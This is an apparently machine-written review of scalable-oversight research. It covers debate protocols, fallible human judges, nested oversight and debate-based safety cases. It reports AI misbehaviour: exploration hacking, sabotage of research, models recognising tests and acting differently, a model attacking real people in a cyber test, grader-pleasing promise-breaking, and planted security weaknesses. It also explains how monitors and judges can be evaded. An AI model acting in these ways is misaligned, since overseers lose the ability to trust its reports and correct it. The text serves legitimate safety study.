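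This amounts to FBS debate with equal weights. In the five-level tree of 99-paper votes, with two thirds in favour each time, a liar must falsify at least 17⁵ of the 99⁵ final answers, or about one in 6,700. Bob finds a false one with probability at least 1 in 1,024, because he ignores subclaims that couldn't help the liar. The prover in the robust protocol must also carry out the whole computation, including all 9.5 billion oracle questions, and the verifier needs a description of that computation in advance. FBS debate fixes only the rule for combining subclaims, so Alice can invent the argument as she goes. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people couldn't describe in this way.

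The second assumption is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, as it can be when it represents a database. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D points, so if D is a billion and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false record passes with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The verifier therefore needs to ask the oracle only one question. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the oracle is no longer a black box.

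The fingerprints and commitments protect only against provers that can't break the underlying cryptography. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption a questionable basis for supervising AI. They cite recent results found by AI against the exponential time hypothesis (a standard assumption about how hard logical problems are to solve) and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that builds on those results.

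The protocol for robust computations needs no cryptography, because the verifier controls the machine that runs the model. Before each question about the record, the verifier restores the model to its state just after it fixed that record. The model then has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adapt its answer to them. The protocol is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, and the number of oracle questions grows only with 1/ε.

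Guan and colleagues tested the protocol's efficiency on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether they suggest a given digit, and the computation took a majority vote over many random sets of pixels. For up to 67 million sets, the verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 oracle questions, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as a direct computation, but the prover took about 60 times as long. The researchers chose images with clear majorities, so the results give little evidence about how many real tasks are robust. Every prover in the test was honest, so the protection against cheating rests on the proof. That proof no longer applies if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, such as an outside file.

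## Fallible judges and stronger debaters

The theorems about debate treat the human judge's answer to each final question as true. Real judges make mistakes, and systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones. Asking several people the same question averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share. Voudouris (2026) warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments towards these shared mistakes.

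*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats debate as a shortcut through an argument too large for people to evaluate in full. At best, the shortcut gives the same verdict as a full evaluation, so if people's biases make that verdict wrong, debate will be wrong too. In a separate comment, Irving notes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new ideas.

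### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's post suggests a partial remedy. It assumes that people answer most questions correctly, but that nobody knows which answers are wrong:

Pr[the human answer to x is wrong] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If the debate reaches one of them, Bob decides the human's answer. With debaters of unlimited power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any such set. This requirement resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues assume for their single-prover protocols.

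It may be too strict for honest arguments. The commenter Wei Dai pointed out that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can overrule 1,000 answers, which is enough to reverse every judgment in a vote on 99 papers.

The choice of μ causes another problem. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally see, but trained debaters might end nearly every debate on a question from that 1%. Developers can observe the questions that debates end on, so they could measure errors on those instead. They would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

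Bob's set is also far too large to write down. Irving proposes to adapt cross-examination by asking a copy of Bob, saved before the debate, whether it rejects a given question. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. However, the copy has to work out in advance which answers it will need to reject, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could determine ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, Irving suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second method sets ε based on competitiveness, not safety. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple,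 because people make more mistakes when tired or rushed, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction.

### Error rates for human checks

Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when a person carries out the checks and sometimes gets them wrong. Their setting has one model and one human checker instead of two debaters. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. Then

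Pr[a false claim passes the check] ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

In the conference schedule example, suppose a bad schedule breaks at least one requirement in ten, so q = 0.9. If the organizer does 95% of checks correctly, a bad schedule passes each check with probability at most 0.905. The organizer rejects the schedule after one failed check and accepts it after enough passes. To keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organizer needs 31 passes. An organizer who makes no mistakes would need 29.

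The mistakes do much more harm to good schedules. Even if the model always gives adequate answers, a good schedule is guaranteed only a 0.95³¹ (about 20%) chance of passing all 31 checks. If the organizer does 99% of checks correctly, 29 passes are enough, and the guaranteed chance rises to about 75%. Stronger checks also help. If each correct check would expose a false claim half the time, five passes are enough at 95% reliability, and a true claim is guaranteed about a 77% chance of acceptance.

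These guarantees hold however the model adapts its answers, but only if the checker's reliability stays at or above the assumed value, c. A model that can confuse or mislead the checker may push that reliability below c. Zhang and colleagues leave users of the method to justify c for each application. Their simulations used a second language model as the checker, so they provide no estimate of c for human checkers.

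### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

In training, debaters also have to find out how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this as *online learning*, in which a learner answers a series of questions and tries to limit its total number of mistakes. In each round, Alice gives a yes-or-no answer, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might follow, but not which one the judge actually follows. They see the verdict but never the correct answer.

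In this model, Alice always has a winning strategy if she gives the right answer, but she may never learn that strategy. In one example, the same question comes up in every round and Alice has two arguments, one strong and one weak. The judge rules for the true answer after the strong argument, whatever Bob replies, but Bob's reply decides the verdict after the weak one. Alice doesn't know which argument is strong, so she picks an answer and an argument at random, and changes them only when she loses.

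If Bob always concedes, Alice has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. In that case, she wins every round and never corrects her mistake. If Bob always opposes her, she loses with every combination except the right answer and the strong argument, which she finds after 1.5 losses on average.

Bob should oppose Alice, but the usual objective gives him no reason to. It judges him by how often he loses in the worst case, and an Alice with perfect arguments beats every strategy in every round, so all his strategies are equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose to judge him by his *regret*, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. The number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

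Regret can still be too weak an objective. In another example, the judge reveals the answer to one question as soon as it comes up, but on other questions Alice has to guess which argument will work, so her worst-case regret is half of all rounds. A strategy that keeps guessing on the easy question has the same worst case and so counts as optimal, although it is wrong half the time if only that question comes up. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

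Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperative agents may be promising. But an Alice who remembered the verdict would do just as well against a hostile Bob, so the example shows a flaw in the objective rather than in competition itself. The cooperative version also assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer, which is what debate training is meant to achieve.

Learning becomes much harder when the judge makes mistakes, even for cooperative debaters. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that the debaters can guarantee not to exceed when the judge is perfectly consistent. For some sets of possible judges, if the judge misjudges k rounds, the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to d · k.

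The proof uses a single yes-or-no question and 4d possible arguments. If the right answer is no, the judge always rules no. If it is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge. Each of the two debaters can try one argument per round, so for d = 10 they can try all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between yes and no in the meantime, they make 10 mistakes. If the judge may wrongly reject the convincing argument up to five times, the debaters can't rule out yes until every argument has failed six times, which takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes with the same strategy.

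In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after every round, except for k rounds in which the feedback is wrong. The number of mistakes is then at most

k + O(√(kL) + L)

where L measures the difficulty of the problem, as d does for debate. For k = 1,000 and L = d = 10, this is about 1,110 if we ignore constant factors, while debate may lead to about 10,000. Over time, an ordinary learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong feedback, but the error rate of debaters may remain several times higher. It can't grow faster than in proportion to d · k, since a randomised strategy limits the expected number of mistakes to 16dk.

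In the proof, every misjudged round affects the one argument that matters, as could happen with a systematic bias. Random errors can also do harm if they are frequent. In another example, the right answer is the same for every question, but one of the four possible combinations of arguments misleads the judge each time. Debaters who argue at random get a correct verdict three quarters of the time, so they soon learn the answer from the majority of verdicts. If the judge also rules wrongly in a random third of all rounds, the share of correct verdicts falls to 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The verdicts then give no information about the answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

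### Questions that remain matters of judgment

For some questions, it isn't clear what a correct judgment would be. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give an example from assessing whether a new AI model is safe, where one subtask is to decide how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree about this, and no clear criterion settles it. Splitting the assessment into subtasks is still useful if each is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. They also expect that training on human approval will leave mainly the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice.

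Correct judgments about the parts can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption and fail together when it is false, the chance is 20%. A majority vote of the studies can't distinguish these cases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such correlated evidence.

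### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The OpenAI experiments of 2019 used people as debaters. More recent experiments use language models, so researchers can compare the results of many debates with known answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

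The problems came from CodeContests+, a set of programming tasks, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked something out for itself, in a review of its correct verdicts:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
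|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. The share of incorrect answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

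In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. These problems occurred together in only two pairings, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It does suggest testing, before relying on a critic, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. This result applies only to judging, because the experiment didn't train any models on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did train a model on a judge's rewards, and found that more turns can help when the judge is weak. With a weakened judge and one reply from Bob, training was much less robust than with the standard judge. Adding a rebuttal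 from Alice brought accuracy almost back to the standard judge's level. When Alice argued without an opponent, she learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced.

### Human judges and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, with three turns of at most 100 words. The study included 507 human judgments across five protocols. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected it.

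In the basic debate condition, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92, p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. With only 92 people, the final debate figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The study gives good evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but not that it makes judges reliable.

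More confident judgments were somewhat more likely to be correct. In a larger sample that included participants from another condition, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments reached that threshold.

Results for model judges without any assigned beliefs varied:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
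|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

None of the other five models changed significantly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little. The loss for Gemma-3-4B is more worrying, because scalable oversight is meant for situations where a small model judges much stronger ones. The statements were short factual claims that no outside expert had checked, so the results may not carry over to long, complex tasks.

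### Rhetoric and juries

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can exploit human biases. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits, and in most debates rewrote one side's arguments in a slanted style. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Among 369 participants, the slant shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right (p = 0.002).

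The four styles had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge and none in the opposite direction, so the average slanted argument may influence people less. But no model had trained against these people, and a debater that learned from thousands of verdicts might find stronger methods. The result also undermines the assumption that a person's reliability stays above a fixed level whatever the model writes.

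Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, but only where the jurors' errors are largely uncorrelated. If five independent jurors are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if they share a bias and each is right only 40% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found signs of both effects. When human participants' votes were weighted by confidence, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among seven different model judges, discussion after the debate improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though not significantly. In these uniform panels, judges in a minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In the diverse panels, they gave up incorrect answers more often, but those panels also used different personas, so the benefit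 may not come from the mix of models.

### As the capability gap grows

A judge that works well today may fail when the debaters improve. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate require that neither debater knows more than the other, and a widening gap between debaters and judge creates a separate problem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot, in general, screen that model reliably.

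Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess:

Pr[the overseer wins] = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time when the evader is 400 points ahead. These ratings measure skill at one game, so the researchers also estimated how that skill changes with a model's general ability. They assumed that skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as the model improves, and levels off once it has mastered the game.

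In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the evaders. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, and on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role. But when models hid flaws in computer code, greater ability helped the evader much more than the overseer.

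Engels and colleagues then calculated the prospects of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Two checks that each work 72% of the time, for example, both work only 52% of the time. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates are:

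| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest of the four success rates, but it still fails almost half the time. All four rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. These estimates assume that the linear trends continue beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested and that the debaters really oppose each other. The study leaves out the possibility that two advanced debaters cooperate to deceive the judge.

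## From a guarantee about answers to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The theorems about debate can supply only part of this argument, because at best they limit how often a model gives wrong answers. A developer also has to show that training produced the behaviour the theorem describes, that this behaviour continues in use, and that the remaining mistakes can't do serious harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote out such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* and marked where evidence is missing.

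Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre on questions that would take a person one to two weeks. After a fixed time, such as 12 hours, it sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Buhl and colleagues propose to train it with prover-estimator debate and to defend four claims:

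1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither could score noticeably higher with a different strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

### Where the debate theorem enters

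The theorem supports the second claim. Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare them with an ideal process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about every endpoint. The theorem has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process.

The developer then needs separate evidence that the ideal process is right. The process must meet the stability condition, meaning that small errors in its parts rarely change its verdict. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank. The human judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Because training needs so many judgments, a model would imitate the judges, and the developer would have to show that it imitates them accurately and doesn't collude with the agent. Even then, a debater might use a word with different meanings in different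 branches of the argument, which judges who see only the endpoints would miss. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

No theorem about debate establishes the first claim. A model might engage in *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For instance, Bob might withhold a certain kind of counterargument because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Alice's false claims would then win, and the scores would level off just as they do at a real equilibrium. One proposed test is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her score doesn't fall, that is evidence against exploration hacking, unless Bob is still avoiding the same arguments. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

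FBS debate, which came out in October 2026, would make the gap less dangerous. Bob follows a fixed procedure that needs no training, and if Alice holds back good arguments, she can only lose debates she should have won. But at the earlier example's 4,700 debates per claim, checking 1,000 of the agent's actions would take 4.7 million judgments, so the developer would again depend on a model that imitates the judges.

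### Continued training and low stakes

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on training that continues while the agent works. Debaters argue about every action, for example about whether it is the right next step, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. They check the finished paper more strictly. A specially trained version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Even so, a paper that exploits a bias shared by all the judges would pass every debate.

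The fourth claim requires low stakes, meaning that a few bad actions can do only limited damage. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is a deliberate step towards sabotage, and that successful sabotage takes at least Z such steps. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and Z is 5. The agent then averages one bad action per run. If errors occur independently, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more.

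However, limiting the average error rate doesn't make errors independent. An agent that behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes five bad actions in the other has the same error rate, and its sabotage succeeds 20% of the time. Retraining doesn't correct this pattern, because the remaining errors are the ones the debates fail to catch. To keep the risk at 0.4% whatever the pattern, the error rate would have to be 0.002%. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the bound for prover-estimator debate guarantees an error rate this low only if the combined error from the estimator and from imperfect training is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

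Resetting the datacentre stops the agent from leaving notes for later runs, but copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, since they are likely to reason alike. If a single bad action can cause a disaster, retraining comes too late and the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. They hope better techniques could support one for early AI systems that do safety research under careful restrictions.

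### Correct answers that serve another purpose

Critics in a debate look for wrong answers, but many questions have several correct answers, and an agent can choose among them to serve a hidden aim. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover correctly argues that it is, using evidence that also hints to the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the debate was not about.

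In doubly-efficient debate, the information that slightly biased reports reveal grows with the number of rounds and the square of the bias. For K = 1, a bias below 1/2,400 barely affects the debater's chance of winning. Ignoring constant factors, revealing most of a yes-or-no secret with a bias of that size would take about six million rounds, so the danger is mainly in very long transcripts.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error over many recent rounds as well as the error in a single report. With 10,000 rounds, the threshold for a challenge is a hundred times lower. Challenging the average gives the judge more work and catches only a persistent bias in one direction. They do not claim that it keeps other information out of the transcript.

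Pfau and Irving (2025) had already described the wider problem in *Unexploitable search*. In their example, researchers ask an AI which experiments to run, and it gives sound advice but never mentions anything they have overlooked. A commenter replied that debate could handle this, because an answer that pointed out the oversight would score higher. The harder case is a side effect so subtle that people can't recognise it even after a good explanation.

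Pfau and Irving's proposal is to make the AI choose at random among good answers, using this game:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer. If the rule doesn't label it evil, she wins.
3. If the rule does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer of similar quality that it doesn't label evil.

Suppose there are ten equally good answers, and Bob's best rules label all but one of them evil. If Alice always gives the same answer, Bob can label it evil and she never wins. If she picks at random, she wins a tenth of the time whichever answer Bob leaves unlabeled, and she can't do better. Assume also that every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart of similar quality. Then at least half of her answers are harmless. This is a weak guarantee for a single answer, but a plan that needs five harmful answers in a row would succeed with a probability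 of at most 1 in 32.

The proof assumes unlimited computing power, and Pfau and Irving don't know whether the game works without it. The commenter also pointed out that Bob's labels may have nothing to do with harm. If Alice always gives harmless answers, Bob could label those evil and push her towards harmful ones. The reply was that most of Bob's possible rules concern irrelevant details, so the game would mainly vary those, but that this probably isn't enough when one harmful answer, such as a hidden weakness in code, could do great damage. The commenter preferred to penalise an AI for departing from what a person would do next, which requires people who are capable enough to imitate.

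### Tests that the model recognises

Developers learn about a model mainly by testing it, and the results are a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that can recognise tests is a distinguisher, with

advantage = | Pr[it suspects a test during a test] − Pr[it suspects a test in real use] |

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 95% of tests. Its advantage is 0.05 if it also suspects this in 90% of real tasks, and 0.85 if it does so in 10% of them.

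Now suppose this model does something harmful in 1% of cases where it suspects a test and 20% where it doesn't. Testers then see harm in about 2% of cases. In real use, the figure is 2.9% if the model suspects a test 90% of the time, but 18.1% if it suspects one 10% of the time. To rule out the larger gap, the tests must be indistinguishable from real use to a class of critics that includes the model. More capable models are likely to be better at telling tests from real use, so this becomes harder over time.

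A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong author cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the changes in behaviour are, or whether they make the model look better or worse.

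A model that thinks nothing in a test is real may be less careful, which could make it look worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the test was simulated.

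Developers already rely on test results in their safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on an alignment assessment, and lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations. Buhl and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having debaters examine every action in real use, so that the agent has no unexamined cases to recognise. But the developer still depends on critics that work during use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

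### Models that work for the grader

Training rewards whatever the *grader* approves, whether the grader is a person, a model or a program. The model being trained may therefore learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader approves what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it is aiming for.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They took two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. The researchers tested an early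 and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The documents also changed what each copy believed about the leadership's wishes, but in the opposite direction. A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second column. The late version followed the grader instead, and the larger gap suggests that this tendency grew during training. The rates come from about 300 trials each and concern versions without safety training, so they don't show how a released model would behave.

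Exploration guarantees would not solve this problem. Such a guarantee could reveal a model that holds back good strategies, because that model gives up reward, but a model that aims to please the grader gives up none. More varied training data may not help either, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as an honest one. The safety case can still hold with such a model as long as debates cover every action and the judges are right. If the judges share a bias, the model has reason to give answers that fit it, and where no grader is present, the debate theorem gives no reason to expect honesty.

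Measuring the tendency is also difficult. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training because models can recognise that a conflict stated in the prompt is a test. In one example, a model sided with the user, reasoning that graders would reward this.

### Critics that improve

A system that withstands today's critics may not withstand next year's. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in its software, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). The company credits language models for the volume. Earlier reviewers had approved this software, which showed only that they had found no remaining flaws they considered serious enough to delay its release. The number of fixes doesn't show how much of the increase comes from better critics and how much from running more of them, or how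 many flaws remain.

Better critics help if the developer can still correct the output, as with a multicalibrated predictor. A research paper is harder to correct once a company has used it to train its next model. The safety case would therefore need a date and a plan for rechecking old results.

The agent may also improve. Buhl and colleagues note that continued training could let it take new and more harmful actions, so that sabotage takes fewer steps than the developers assumed. An estimate of Z = 5 might be right when the agent starts work but too high a few months later.

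### A limit on harm with a panel of overseers

Another approach is to limit the rate of harm during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a method called *Calibrated Collective Oversight*. A strong agent proposes several actions, and a panel of weaker overseers scores them. One of the options is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of the default:

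penalty of a = Σ | overseer i's score for a − overseer i's score for the default |

The system takes the action with the highest value of

(usefulness to the agent) − caution × penalty

and then adjusts its level of caution:

new caution = old caution + step × (harm − target)

Harm is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.3, each harmful action raises caution by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset the increase from one harmful action, so caution stays level overall when one action in 20 is harmful.

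Overman and Bayati prove that after N actions

share of harmful actions ≤ target + ((C − c₀)/step + 1)/N

where c₀ is the initial caution and C is a level at which the system always chooses the default. For C = 3, c₀ = 0 and a step of 0.3, the extra term after 300 actions is 11/300, so the limit is about 8.7%. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an opponent, and makes no assumption about how typical they are.

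In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of coming from an agent with instructions to insert a security weakness. The least thorough was always safe and served as the default. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The published rates correspond to these counts:

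| Target | Harmful patches used (of 300) | Issues solved (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0 | 36 |
| 1% | 4 | 39 |
| 5% | 15 | 43 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 25% | 63 | 59 |
| No oversight | 165 | 87 |

The rates stay close to or below their targets, but the benefit is small. With a target of 5%, the system solves seven more issues than the default alone and uses 15 harmful patches. The panel's judgment added very little to this result, because using the most thorough patch in 27 randomly chosen cases and the default in the rest would solve about five more issues than the default alone, also with about 15 harmful patches.

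The method did better in a second experiment with text-based adventure games. With a target of 10%, it reduced avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. A model counted the violations, so the results leave out any it failed to recognise.

These results show that feedback after each action is the main limit on harm, while the quality of the panel determines how much useful work the system can still do. The method therefore requires someone to notice the harm. If reviewers miss half the harmful actions at random, the system keeps the noticed rate near 5%, but the real rate is near 10%. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained a weakness, but a company that uses an agent's code may not find out about a weakness for years.

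The proof also assumes that every action other than the default has a penalty above zero. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, the action's penalty is zero and no amount of caution can block it. Each time the action does harm, the system's caution rises and it rejects more of the other actions, but it keeps taking the harmful one.

A very small penalty is almost as bad. Suppose the harmful action is 0.6 points more useful than the default and has a penalty of 0.01. Caution must reach 60 before the system rejects the action. If caution starts at zero, with a target of 5% and a step of 0.3, it reaches 60 only after 211 harmful actions in a row. Overman and Bayati therefore don't consider the method well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately in those cases.
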